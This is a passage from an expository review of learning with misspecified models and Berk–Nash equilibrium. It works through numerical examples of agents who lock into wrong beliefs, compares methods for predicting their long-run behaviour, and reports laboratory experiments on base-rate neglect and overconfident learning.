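Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 paper formalises a larger error of this kind, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. An instructor sees a student's first performance, praises or criticises it, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the feedback has no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the feedback plus noise. Students who did badly usually do better the next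 time, and they are the ones who were criticised, so in the instructor's best-fitting model criticism improves performance. Praise appears to harm it for the same reason.

The instructor also incurs a penalty for undeserved feedback, in proportion to how far the first performance was from average. If this penalty is 1.81 per point, in equilibrium the instructor criticises every performance below +1, which is 84 per cent of them. The instructor believes that criticism adds 0.29 to the next performance and praise takes away 1.53. For a student criticised after a first performance of 0.9, the instructor expects an average second performance of 1.19. The true average is 0, and the instructor sees such results repeatedly.

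A misspecified equilibrium does not always leave the agent worse off. In another example from the same paper, a worker pays tax at a rate that rises with income but believes that the marginal rate, the tax on an extra unit of income, is constant. Suppose that effort x produces an average income of x and has a cost of x²/2, and that the tax is a quarter of the square of income. The best effort is 0.667. A worker who fits a straight line with an intercept to tax and income also settles at 0.667, because the choice of effort depends on the marginal rate and the line gives the right marginal rate at the current effort. A worker who assumes that tax is a fixed proportion of income learns the average rate, which is half the marginal rate, and settles at 0.8.

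### An overconfident agent

A wrong model can also lead an agent away from a correct belief and an optimal action. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows this for people who overestimate their own ability while learning about an external factor that affects what they should do. Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter works out a simple case in which output is (α + a)θ plus noise, where α is ability, a is effort and θ is the return to effort. To add numbers of our own, suppose effort costs a²/2 and true ability and the true return are both 1. The expected payoff is then 1 + a − a²/2, which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at an effort of 1.

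The agent is certain that its ability is 2 and learns only the return, θ. It sets its effort equal to its estimate of θ, because the last unit of effort then costs as much as it appears to bring in. Suppose it starts with the correct estimate, 1, and so chooses the best effort, also 1. It expects an output of (2 + 1) × 1 = 3 but gets an average of 2. It attributes the shortfall to the return and lowers its estimate of θ to 2/3.

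With an effort of 0.667, average output is 1.667, and the best-fitting return is 1.667/2.667 = 0.625. At an effort of 0.625, the estimate falls again, to 0.619. In general, an effort of a leads to the estimate (1 + a)/(2 + a), which equals a when a² + a = 1. The only equilibrium is therefore an effort of 0.618, where the payoff is about 1.43. These steps assume the agent keeps each effort long enough for the resulting data to determine its belief. An agent that weighs its whole record equally moves more gradually.

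At the equilibrium, the agent predicts an output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which matches the true average. But it underestimates what extra effort would produce. Raising its effort to 1 would increase its effort cost by 0.309 and its output by 0.382, but the agent expects output to rise by only 0.236. Trying different efforts would not correct the belief, because every effort, and any combination of efforts, leads to an estimate below 1. The estimate approaches the truth only at very high efforts, where the error in ability hardly affects output.

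Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of learning self-defeating because each time the agent lowers its effort, its output again falls short of what it expected and its estimate falls further. An agent that makes the reverse error, believing its ability is 0.5, overestimates the return and raises its effort from 1 to 1.333, but then lowers it to about 1.28 after seeing the new data.

In this example, underconfident learning is self-limiting but more harmful than overconfident learning. The agent that underestimates its ability by 0.5 loses 0.039 per period, while one that overestimates it by 0.5 loses 0.024. Heidhues and colleagues, by contrast, describe such underconfident learning as self-limiting and therefore not very harmful.

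### A buyer who ignores selection

In the overconfidence example, the agent's action changes how much it produces. An action can also change which cases the agent sees. Esponda (2008), in *Behavioral Equilibrium in Economies with Adverse Selection*, studies buyers who do not realise that the price they offer affects the quality of what they get. Sellers accept only offers that are at least what the good is worth to them, so a low offer attracts only poor goods and a higher one attracts better goods as well.

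Suppose the good's value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the good is worth 60 more to the buyer. An offer of 60 succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The goods the buyer gets are worth 30 to their sellers on average and 90 to the buyer, so the expected profit per offer is 0.6 × (90 − 60) = 18, the highest possible for any offer.

The naive buyer knows how often each offer succeeds but assumes that the average value of the goods is the same at every price. After offering 60 for a long time, it believes that goods are worth 90 on average, so its best offer seems to be half that, 45. At 45 the goods it buys are worth only 82.5 on average, so it lowers its offer to 41.25, and its offers keep falling towards 40. At 40 it buys goods worth 80 on average, as it expects, and makes an average profit of 16 per offer. It thinks that offering 60 would earn 0.6 × (80 − 60)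 = 12, when it would really earn 18.

This buyer learns a good's value only after buying it. If it also saw the values of the goods it failed to buy, the equilibrium would change but the error would remain, because the buyer would still assume that value and asking price are independent. Esponda and Pouzo compare these cases in their 2016 paper. With the extra information, the buyer learns that goods are worth 110 on average and offers 55, which earns 17.9. The information raises its earnings here, but the effect depends on how much there is to gain from trade.

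If the good is worth only 10 more to the buyer than to the seller, the best offer is 10, with a profit of 0.50. A buyer that sees only what it buys offers 6.67 and earns 0.44. A buyer that sees every good learns that their average value is 60 and offers 30, expecting a profit of 0.3 × (60 − 30) = 9 per offer. That average is accurate for all goods, but the buyer gets only those whose sellers accept 30. These are worth 25 on average, so it loses 1.50 per offer. The data from its own purchases show the loss in every period, but no model in its class can account for those data.

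### Environments with states

In all these examples, the agent faces the same decision every time. In a *Markov decision process*, the decision also depends on a state, such as a firm's stock or a machine's condition, and each action affects the next state. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends the definition to this setting. An equilibrium is now a distribution m over pairs of states and actions, supported by a belief. The actions must be optimal under the belief, taking future payoffs into account, and the belief must give positive probability only to the models that best fit the transitions between states, weighted by m. The distribution must also be *stationary*, meaning that the share of time spent in each state is the share that the true environment produces when the agent behaves this way.

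The new condition matters because behaviour determines which states the agent learns about. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses high or low effort for each task. High effort always succeeds but lowers the payoff. Low effort has no such penalty and succeeds more often after a success than after a failure, but the agent believes that the previous result makes no difference. Suppose a success is worth 1, high effort subtracts 0.4, and low effort succeeds with probability 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. The best policy is low effort after a success and high effort after a failure, which earns an average of 0.767 per task.

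If the agent always makes a low effort, it succeeds half the time in the long run, so it estimates low effort's probability of success at 0.5. This is worse than the sure 0.6 from high effort, so it switches to high effort. If it always makes a high effort, every task follows a success, so an occasional low effort succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the agent switches back to low effort.

In equilibrium, the agent chooses low effort in five periods out of six, regardless of the previous result. Two thirds of its tasks then succeed in the long run, so its estimate for low effort is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the two efforts look equally good. It earns an average of 0.6, no more than it would from always choosing high effort. This calculation follows Esponda and Pouzo in considering only policies that ignore the previous result, which is natural for an agent that thinks that result is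 irrelevant.

Every such problem with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium, under conditions on the model class like those for repeated decisions. A problem with infinitely many states may not have one. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives conditions under which an equilibrium exists, and an example that has none because the state never settles into a stationary distribution. An agent that controls something that grows without limit may therefore have no long-run behaviour that this method can find.

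### Computing the equilibria

With two actions, one can find the equilibria by hand, but the number of policies grows quickly with the number of states. It is easier to start from the models. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, consider an agent with a finite list of models and give a method based on linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. For each model on the list, the calculation has three steps:

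1. Find the best policy under the model. The variables of the linear program are the discounted numbers of times that the agent expects to take each action in each state.
2. Find how often the agent would really take each action in each state if it followed that policy in the true environment.
3. Use these frequencies as weights to calculate the average KL divergence of every model on the list. If none fits better than the model from the first step, the model and its policy form an equilibrium.

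Zhu and Han also combine the steps into one system of conditions, which they present as equivalent to equilibrium. As written, the system requires only that the numbers in the first step be possible under the model, not that they maximise the payoff. Anyone who uses the system has to add that second requirement, because otherwise policies that the agent would not choose could also satisfy it.

Checking one model at a time can also miss equilibria in which the agent remains unsure between models. An example is the two-action model with success chances of 0.2 for S and 0.4 for H, when the agent allows only θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. An agent certain of 0.8 always plays S, and 0.2 then fits the data better, while one certain of 0.2 always plays H, and 0.8 then fits better. Neither model passes the test, but there is an equilibrium in which the agent gives each model probability one half and plays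 S a quarter of the time. With those beliefs it is indifferent between the actions, and with that mix of actions both models fit equally well. A complete search therefore has to cover ties between actions and ties between models.

Zhu and Han propose another method for continuous classes. For every value of θ, it finds the best policy under θ and measures how well θ fits the data from that policy. It then picks the value with the best fit. The result is not always an equilibrium, although they state that it is. If θ in the same example can take any value between 0.01 and 0.99, the method picks θ = 0.5 and always playing H, where the divergence is 0.020. But data from always playing H fit θ = 0.6 perfectly, and an agent that believes θ = 0.6 plays S. The true equilibrium has a larger divergence, 0.063. The method fails because it lets the data change with θ, whereas an equilibrium requires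 θ to fit best with the data held fixed.

The paper's treatment of the jump in behaviour when two actions are nearly equal is more useful. Zhu and Han add a small reward for randomness, so the agent's choice probabilities change smoothly with its belief. One can then look for a belief that reproduces itself under the smoothed policy. In the example, this gives S a share of 0.335 when the weight on randomness is 0.1. When the weight is 0.01, the share is 0.263, already close to the exact value of 0.25.

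The numerical test of these methods uses a problem with three states and four models, each of which mixes the true transition probabilities with a different amount of noise. An online learning algorithm came to select the least noisy model in about 82 per cent of rounds. That model fits best whatever the agent does, so the test lacks the feedback between beliefs and data that defines a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and it does not show whether the methods can deal with that feedback.

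### Where the model class comes from

The procedure takes the model class as given, and its results depend heavily on which models the class contains. If the overconfident agent could also learn its ability, its class would contain the truth. It might still settle at an effort of 0.618, since an ability of 2 and a return of 0.618 fit everything it observes at that effort. But trying a few other efforts would now reveal the error, which it would not do for the original agent. The original agent's mistake is permanent because the agent is certain of its ability, and the definition does not explain where that certainty comes from.

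To predict what a real agent will do, an analyst needs separate evidence that the agent uses the proposed class of models. Otherwise the analyst can choose a class after seeing the behaviour, and a suitable choice will often make that behaviour an equilibrium. The analyst can read the class from the code of a program with an explicit model, but has to infer it for a person or a language model, and several classes may account for the same actions.

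The definition also does not explain why the agent never doubts its class of models. Bayes' rule only compares models within the class, so evidence that counts equally against all of them does not change the agent's beliefs. This is why the buyer who expects to earn 9 per offer but loses 1.50 stays in equilibrium, although anyone who looked at the accounts would suspect a mistake. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo consider it natural to assume that an agent has no such doubts when it does not recognise its own bias. They add that many agents know their models are approximations, which raises the questions of which wrong models would survive in the long run and how an agent should act if it suspects that its own model is wrong.

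## Working out which behaviour learning leads to

A learning agent may reach only some of the possible equilibria, and its actions may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. An agent that settles on one action eventually has data almost entirely from that action, so its belief concentrates on the models that best fit those data. Since the agent keeps choosing the action, the action must be optimal under such a belief.

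The converse fails because the definition describes an agent that already has unlimited data from its equilibrium behaviour. A real learner starts with a prior and little data, so early luck affects what it tries next. Consider again the agent that chooses between S, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and H, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and wrongly assumes that the two chances sum to 1. Suppose it allows only two values for S's chance of success, 0.3 and 0.7. Each success of S or failure of H multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and any other result divides them by 7/3. The agent plays S when the odds are above one and H when they are below. Always playing S and always playing H are both equilibria.

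While the agent plays S, the odds rise with probability 0.6 and fall with probability 0.4, so from one step above even, the chance of ever returning to even is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. While it plays H, the odds rise with probability only 0.1, so from one step below even, the chance of returning is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Suppose the agent starts at even odds and plays H when indifferent. The odds then rise and never return to even with probability 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033, and fall and never return with probability 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. The agent therefore ends up playing S forever with probability 0.033/0.833 = 0.04. If it plays S when indifferent, the same calculation gives 0.36. The tie-breaking rule does not affect which single actions are equilibria, but the agent is nine times as likely to end up playing S, the worse one, if it plays S rather than H when indifferent.

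### A seller that never settles

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) first showed that a wrong model can keep a seller's price from converging. The seller chooses between two prices, 2 and 10. If it keeps either price for a long time, the other comes to look better, so neither is an equilibrium. With a correct model, the seller's price would converge to the best one.

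The share of periods in which the seller charges 10 does converge. Call this share σ. When σ is small, the best-fitting line has an intercept of 40, the highest the seller allows, and a slope of

β = (3 + 92σ)/(1 + 24σ)

The slope rises with σ because a slope of 3 predicts 10 sales at the high price, and the seller makes only 2 sales there. With an intercept of 40, the expected revenue is 10(40 − 10β) at the high price and 2(40 − 2β) at the low one. These are equal when β = 10/3, which happens at σ = 1/36. When σ is below 1/36, the seller prefers to charge 10, which raises σ, and when σ is above 1/36, the seller prefers to charge 2, which lowers it. In the long run the seller therefore charges 10 in one period out of 36.

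The seller's belief converges to the line where the two prices look equally good, so smaller and smaller changes in belief are enough to make it switch prices. Switching lowers its earnings only slightly, to an average of 66.7 per period, compared with 68 if it always charged 2.

Convergence can be slow because each period changes the share less than the one before. If the seller started with 100 periods at the high price, it would then charge 2 until about period 3,600, when those 100 periods would make up 1/36 of its record. Someone who watched it for 3,000 periods could easily conclude that it had settled on 2.

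### Actions that persist once the agent is nearly convinced

One way to narrow down the candidates is to ask whether an agent will stay at an equilibrium if its beliefs are close to those that support it. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) answers this for agents with finitely many actions and outcomes and any discount factor. The answer depends on what happens when several models fit equally well.

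In one example, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks they are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half of all customers buy, whereas 37.5 per cent would buy under the low range and 62.5 per cent under the high range, so the two ranges fit equally badly. Since 5 is the best price if the high range is right, it is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and the only one.

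Yet the seller cannot settle at a price of 5. Each sale at that price multiplies the odds on the high range by 5/3, and each refusal multiplies them by 3/5. Sales and refusals are equally likely, so the belief keeps swinging, as it does for the agent with two equally good biases for a fair coin. Eventually the low range becomes more probable, and a price of 4 then looks better. At 4, 75 per cent of customers buy, exactly as the high range predicts, so the belief moves back towards the high range and the seller returns to 5.

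The seller gains little from leaving the price of 5. While it charges 4, its belief drifts back toward the range where it charges 5, so its visits to 4 are short on average. While it charges 5, its belief has no drift, and the average length of its stays there is infinite. If the seller is myopic, the share of periods at 5 therefore approaches one, and it earns about 2.5 per customer, although a price of 4 would earn 3. An agent can suffer nearly all the losses of lock-in without ever settling on one action.

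Fudenberg and colleagues call an equilibrium *uniformly strict* if its action is the only best choice under every belief over the models that best fit the data the action produces. A price of 5 fails this test because 4 is the best price under one of its two best-fitting models. They prove that an action passes the test exactly when it is *uniformly stable*. An action is uniformly stable if play converges to it with a probability as close to one as desired when the prior is concentrated enough on models whose predictions for that action are close to those of the best-fitting models. An agent with such a prior takes the action, and the resulting data tend to keep its belief concentrated on those models. A patient agent also keeps taking the action, because it expects to learn too little from other actions to make up for the payoff it would lose by trying them.

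Always playing S passes the test. When the agent is three steps above even, the odds on 0.7 are 12.7 to 1, and its chance of ever returning to even odds is (2/3)³ = 0.30. When it is ten steps above, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, and the chance is below 0.02.

Even if an action is stable, an agent with an ordinary prior may never get that close. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore ask when an action is *positively attractive*, meaning that the agent has some chance of settling on it from every prior that covers the whole model class. Uniformly strict equilibria have this property if the agent believes that its actions do not affect the outcomes. The agent that chooses between S and H believes this, because it treats a success of S and a failure of H as the same event and thinks its choice does not affect the chance of that event. A prior that favours H can make lock-in on S unlikely, but only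 a prior that excludes some of the models can rule it out.

A second condition covers problems in which good results make the agent more optimistic and optimism leads it to do more. In an example from the same paper, an agent chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which succeeds with probability 1/12, 1/2 or 9/10. A success pays as much as the effort level, and effort costs half its level, so the best effort is 2, with an average payoff of 0.8. The agent believes the chances are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, plus an unknown skill term between −1/4 and 1/4. If it keeps choosing 0, it succeeds one time in twelve and concludes that its skill is −1/4. It then expects an effort of 2 to succeed only 5/12 of the time and lose 1/6 on average, so it continues to choose 0. If it starts with an effort of 2, it concludes that its skill is 0.23 and keeps choosing 2. Both outcomes have positive probability under every prior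 that covers the full range of skill.

Without such conditions, an agent may never reach a stable equilibrium. In another of their examples, a central bank thinks the probability that speculators would attack a pegged currency is either 10 or 90 per cent. The true probability is 10 per cent, and pegging is a uniformly strict equilibrium. But speculators never attack a floating currency, so a bank that starts out sure enough of 90 per cent lets its currency float and never learns the true probability.

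### Following the shares of actions

The stability test does not identify long-run behaviour when no single action passes it, as with Nyarko's seller. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, instead follow the share of periods in which the agent has taken each action. They prove that after enough time, the agent's belief is concentrated on models that fit almost as well as possible given the current shares, even if the shares keep changing. The shares therefore determine the belief, up to an error that shrinks over time, and the belief determines the next action.

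If σₜ is an action's share after t periods, taking the action once more changes the share by (1 − σₜ)/(t + 1), and taking another changes it by −σₜ/(t + 1). Because these steps shrink, the path of the shares comes to resemble a smooth curve that always heads towards the action that currently looks best. For Nyarko's seller, the curve obeys

dσ/ds = 1 − σ if σ < 1/36, and dσ/ds = −σ if σ > 1/36

where s grows like the logarithm of the number of periods. At exactly 1/36 the seller is indifferent, so the curve can move in either direction or stay. An equation that allows several directions at some points is called a *differential inclusion*. Every solution here leads to 1/36, and Esponda and colleagues prove that the actual share then converges to it with probability one.

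The method also shows which mixed equilibria an agent can reach. When S succeeds 60 per cent of the time and H 90 per cent, and the agent allows any value of θ, the agent chooses S in 80 per cent of periods at the mixed equilibrium. This equilibrium is *repelling*, because a share of S above 80 per cent keeps rising and a share below it keeps falling. The agent converges to it with probability zero. When S succeeds 20 per cent of the time and H 40 per cent, the share of S returns to its equilibrium value of 25 per cent from either side.

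The smooth approximation alone cannot rule out convergence to a repelling equilibrium, because a curve that starts exactly there can stay there. Esponda and colleagues add that the agent must still act in the next period. This shifts the shares slightly, and the curve from the new point leads away.

The results are strongest when the model class has a single parameter. If each mix of actions has one best-fitting value and there are finitely many equilibrium values, the belief converges with probability one, because a point that moves along a line by such a rule cannot cycle. The overconfident agent and the naive buyer from the previous section fit this case if they choose from finitely many actions. For both, a higher belief leads to a higher action, which in turn raises the belief. Their actions converge to a single-action equilibrium, as long as all such equilibria are strict.

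With more parameters, even the shares may never converge. Esponda and colleagues describe an agent with three actions, each of which raises the average of a different indicator from 0 to 1. The agent thinks that the indicators do not depend on its actions, so its estimate of each one equals the share of the corresponding action. To make the payoffs concrete, suppose that:

- action 1 pays the third indicator minus twice the second
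- action 2 pays the first indicator minus twice the third
- action 3 pays the second indicator minus twice the first

Taking action 1 for long enough then makes action 2 look best, and in the same way action 2 leads to action 3 and action 3 leads back to action 1. The only equilibrium is equal shares, and it is repelling. From any other starting point, the shares approach a cycle in which each run of one action lasts as long as all the periods before it. For example, suppose the agent has shares of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7 after 1,000 periods. It takes action 2 until period 2,000, when the shares are 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7, then takes action 3 until period 4,000, and so on. A long run of one action is therefore weak evidence that an agent has settled, even if the run makes up half of its history.

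The differential inclusion is hard to solve when there are many actions or parameters. When several models fit equally well but predict different data, the shares can converge to a point that is not a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because the agent takes different actions under different beliefs.

### How a tiny error can decide the outcome

In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (2023), Frick, Iijima and Ishii partly restore the martingale argument behind Doob's theorem for agents whose model class excludes the truth. They raise the odds of one model against another to a small positive power q. This quantity is a *supermartingale* if its expected next value under the true law is never higher than its present value. A supermartingale that cannot be negative converges with probability one, and its chance of ever reaching c times its present value is at most 1/c.

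The agent that plays S shows why the power matters. Its odds of 0.3 against 0.7 are multiplied by 3/7 with probability 0.6 and by 7/3 with probability 0.4. The average factor is 1.19, so the odds rise in expectation even though 0.7 fits better. Raising the odds to the power q = 0.478 changes the factors to about 1/1.5 and 1.5, and their average is 0.6/1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1. If the agent starts three steps from even in favour of 0.7, the chance of returning to even is therefore at most 1/1.5³ = 0.30, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

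Frick and colleagues say that one model dominates another under an action if the second model's odds against the first, raised to some power q, behave in this way. Certainty in a model is locally stable if, with the same q for every rival, the model dominates them all under the actions the agent takes when it is nearly certain. It is unstable if the same rival dominates the model under all those actions. The local results cover agents that consider finitely many models and whose actions change continuously with their beliefs near certainty.

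This test uses the data the agent collects just before it becomes certain, which matters if the agent would stop getting informative data once it was certain. Suppose a person's ability is either 1 or 2, and an effort of a succeeds with probability 0.30 + a × ability. The person believes the constant is 0.29, so gives ability slightly too much credit for success. The person makes some effort while unsure, but the effort shrinks to zero as they become certain of either value. At zero effort, both values predict a success probability of 0.29, so certainty in either one is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

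Let the true ability be 1. At an effort of 0.1, the success rate is 40 per cent. An ability of 1 predicts 39 per cent and an ability of 2 predicts 49 per cent, so the true ability fits better. But at an effort of 0.01, the success rate is 31 per cent, and the predictions are 30 and 31 per cent. The wrong ability now fits perfectly, and it fits better than the true one at all efforts below about 0.02.

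The belief therefore cannot converge to the true ability of 1, because whenever the person is nearly certain of 1, effort is low and the evidence favours 2. When the person is nearly certain of 2, effort is also low and the evidence again favours 2. Each time the belief gets close to certainty in 2, it has a positive chance of staying there for good, and eventually it does. If the true ability is 2, the evidence favours 2 at every effort. The person thus becomes certain of the higher ability in both cases, even if the error in the constant is a hundred times smaller. Frick and colleagues prove that with more than two possible abilities, the belief converges to the highest, whatever the truth.

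The theorem does not establish how long this takes. If the error is only 0.0001, the evidence counts against the truth only at efforts below about 0.0002, and by then the person is almost certain of the truth. The belief may then stay close to the truth for a very long time, so the limit may not matter for an agent with a short life.

Small errors are often harmless. If the overconfident agent of the previous section believed that its ability was 1.01 instead of the true 1, it would settle at an effort of 0.995, close to the best effort of 1. Its output stays informative however sure it becomes, so a small error shifts the best fit only slightly. Small errors are more worrying in agents that gather less information as they become more certain, but they can also do harm in other ways. Esponda and Pouzo describe a result of Murooka and Yamamoto for two players who see a joint outcome but not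 each other's actions, where each player assumes that the other shares its beliefs. Even with an arbitrarily small error in those beliefs, the players' estimates have zero probability of staying close to the truth.

### A bound on all long-run behaviour

Sometimes it is enough to know which actions an agent will eventually stop taking. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) gives a procedure for finding such actions without solving the dynamics. The procedure starts with all the agent's actions. For each possible mix of them, it finds the best-fitting models and keeps every action that is optimal under some belief over those models. It drops the actions that it did not keep for any mix, then repeats these steps with the rest until no more drop out. With probability one, every action that the agent takes infinitely often is in the final set.

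For example, the overconfident agent believes that its ability is 2. After a long time at an effort of a, it estimates the return as (1 + a)/(2 + a) and chooses an effort equal to that estimate. Any effort from zero upwards, or any mix of such efforts, gives an estimate between 0.5 and 1, which rules out efforts outside this range in the long run. Efforts between 0.5 and 1 lead to estimates between 0.6 and 0.667, those lead to estimates between 0.615 and 0.625, and the range keeps shrinking towards 0.618. Since only that effort remains, the agent's effort converges to it with probability one.

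The bound can also be uninformative. In Nyarko's problem it rules out neither price, because a record with few periods at 10 supports charging 10 and a record with many supports charging 2. It also rules out neither S nor H when their chances of success are 0.6 and 0.9. But if the chances are 0.8 for S and 0.3 for H, every mix of the two gives a best fit between 0.7 and 0.8, so H is ruled out immediately. No prior that covers the class can then keep the agent playing H.

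### Why looking ahead can prevent settling

When the model class contains the truth, patience usually reduces the risk of lock-in, because a patient agent experiments more. When the class is misspecified, patience can keep the agent experimenting forever. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, show this with a seller who has three possible prices, labelled −1, 0 and 1, and two wrong theories of demand. The table gives the average profit per unit of time, measured from a common baseline.

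| Price | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

If the seller believes theory 1, it charges 1 and earns −1.3. This is closer to theory 2's prediction of −3 than to theory 1's of 1, so the seller's belief moves towards theory 2. If it believes theory 2, it charges −1 and the evidence favours theory 1. At the middle price both theories predict 0, so the profit provides no evidence about which is right.

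A myopic seller chooses the middle price whenever it gives each theory a probability of at least 1/4. Its belief moves from either extreme into that range and then stops changing. The middle price is the best of the three, so the seller settles on the best action even though its model is wrong.

A patient seller expects to benefit from finding out which theory is right. Let r be its discount rate and σ the standard deviation of profit per unit of time. At even odds, a plan that never uses the middle price has an expected value of

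−1 + 2/√(1 + rσ²/2)

under the seller's beliefs, while the middle price is worth 0. The plan is better if r is below 6/σ². With σ = 10, for example, this means a discount rate below 6 per cent per unit of time. Such a seller never charges the middle price. It expects its experiments to settle the question soon, as they would if either theory were true, but each theory leads it to a price whose results favour the other. It moves back and forth forever and earns −1.3 when it could earn −0.3.

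The exact threshold is specific to this example, and the general results of Fudenberg and colleagues cover only agents with two models in continuous time. But the mechanism requires only a decision that looks worth investigating and a model class in which no model keeps fitting the data once the agent investigates. Making an agent more patient is therefore a safe remedy for lock-in only if its model class is good enough for experiments to lead to a stable answer.

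### Choosing a method

Rationalizability is a good first test because it requires only the best fit for each mix of actions. If only one action survives, the agent will converge to it and no further analysis is needed. If several survive and the agent has few actions to choose from, the next step is to test each one for uniform strictness. This shows which actions a confident agent will keep, and it is the best test for an agent that is patient or starts with strong beliefs from earlier training or experience.

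If no action passes, or if the average payoff matters more than the final action, it is better to follow the shares. This is easiest with two actions or one parameter, when a graph is usually enough. The supermartingale test is more suitable for an agent with a continuous range of actions and a finite list of models, especially if the agent collects less data as it becomes certain. If both the actions and the parameters are continuous, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence for agents whose beliefs can be summarised by one number. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) gives conditions that distinguish beliefs that converge from beliefs that keep cycling.

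None of these methods generally gives the probability of each outcome from a particular prior. One can sometimes calculate it directly, as for S and H, but most agents require simulation. The simulated agent should have the same prior, tie-breaking rule and discount factor as the real one, and the simulation should cover several possible truths. Because the shares move on a logarithmic time scale, it is better to compare results after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 periods than after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000.

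## Experiments with people and language models

The agents in the theory have a fixed model class, take in all their data and apply Bayes' rule. A real learner may do none of this and still end up with a wrong belief that looks just like theirs. An experiment therefore has to find out both whether a learner stays wrong and why.

### A wrong answer that survives 200 rounds of feedback

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, studied *base-rate neglect*, the habit of ignoring how common something is when interpreting evidence about it. They told 64 students that 15 of 100 projects were successes and that a test of each project was right 80 per cent of the time. They then asked the students for the chance that a randomly drawn project was a success if its test was positive. On average, 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures test positive, so the correct answer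 is 12/29, or 41 per cent. More than half of the students answered 80 per cent.

The task then continued for 200 rounds, each with a new project. After every round the students saw whether the project had succeeded, and a list of all past results stayed on the screen. The average answer fell from 64 to 53 per cent over the first 100 rounds, but after 200 it was still 54 per cent. By then a typical student had seen about 58 positive tests, 24 of them from successes. That record is about a billion times more likely if 41 per cent of positive tests come from successes than if 80 per cent do.

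A control group of 64 students got the same kind of feedback but did not know the figures of 15 and 80 per cent. Their average answer ended at 46 per cent, so the group with less information came closer to the truth. Among the students who knew the figures, those who had started with the neglectful answer of 80 per cent did worse than the control group, and the others ended up about as accurate as the control group.

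In a further treatment, the experimenters told students after the first round that their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones, and the average answer ended at 43 per cent. This counts against the explanation that the earlier students had a misspecified model class that allowed no answer but 80 per cent. The students could evidently imagine other answers, but had been too sure of their first one to look for them.

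Students who knew the two figures also paid less attention to the results. In another pair of treatments, students could commit at any point to their current answer for all remaining rounds, although this did not let them leave early. Half of those who knew the two figures committed within about 20 rounds, compared with 6 per cent of those who did not. When the screen summarised past results as frequencies, the average answers ended at 44 per cent with the two figures and 41 per cent without them. Using a simple learning model, Esponda and colleagues estimate that overconfidence and inattention contributed about equally to the original gap.

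The students' answers had no effect on which projects they saw, so the experiment does not test the full feedback loop between actions and data. But it does show that confidence can keep people from taking in information even when the data keep arriving. Esponda and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory, in which Indonesian seaweed farmers kept neglecting pod size because they never examined their harvests in a way that would have revealed its importance.

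In a voting problem, subjects who knew the underlying figures again did worse in the long run than those who did not. The difference disappeared when the experimenters described the options in a more complicated way, which made people less confident in their first answer, so an error may last longer when the problem looks easy.

### Overconfident guessers

In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) tested the full loop described by Heidhues and colleagues, in which an overconfident agent blames disappointing results on the environment and so chooses worse and worse actions. Their subjects were 171 men, mostly students at the University of Bonn, who took an intelligence test and then estimated how they ranked. Of these, 79 overestimated their rank, 79 underestimated it and 13 got it right.

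Each man then played six rounds in which he had four attempts to guess a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After a guess, he saw a payoff of

20 + 0.8 × (28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × distance)

plus a small random error. Here rank runs from 0 to 1, and distance is the gap between the guess and the number. Tables showed him which combinations of rank and number would produce each payoff.

Suppose the hidden number is 0 and the man overestimates his rank by 0.15. His first guess is 0, which is correct, but the payoff is lower than he expected. If he is certain of his rank, he can explain the shortfall only by concluding that the hidden number is about −3, so he guesses −3. This lowers the payoff further, and his next guesses are −5 and −6.

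The overconfident men did much the same. Their second, third and fourth guesses were on average 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5 too low, although the change from the third guess to the fourth was too small to distinguish from chance. The men who underestimated their rank first guessed 2.8 too high and then reduced the error to 1.3, again as the theory predicts.

In half of the rounds, the feedback after the second and third guesses depended only on the first guess, so it contained nothing new. The overconfident men's guesses in those rounds stayed about 3 too low. Götte and Kozakiewicz compare the two kinds of round and estimate that informative feedback moved the fourth guess 1.8 further from the truth. This is good evidence for the loop, because a general tendency to guess low would have affected both kinds of round equally.

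The errors were about 40 per cent smaller than predicted, mainly because some of the men changed their opinion of themselves. Over the experiment, the average overestimate fell from 29 to 17 percentage points, and 18 per cent of the overconfident men ended with a correct estimate. The theory explains 52 per cent of the variation in later guesses, and 74 per cent when these changes are taken into account.

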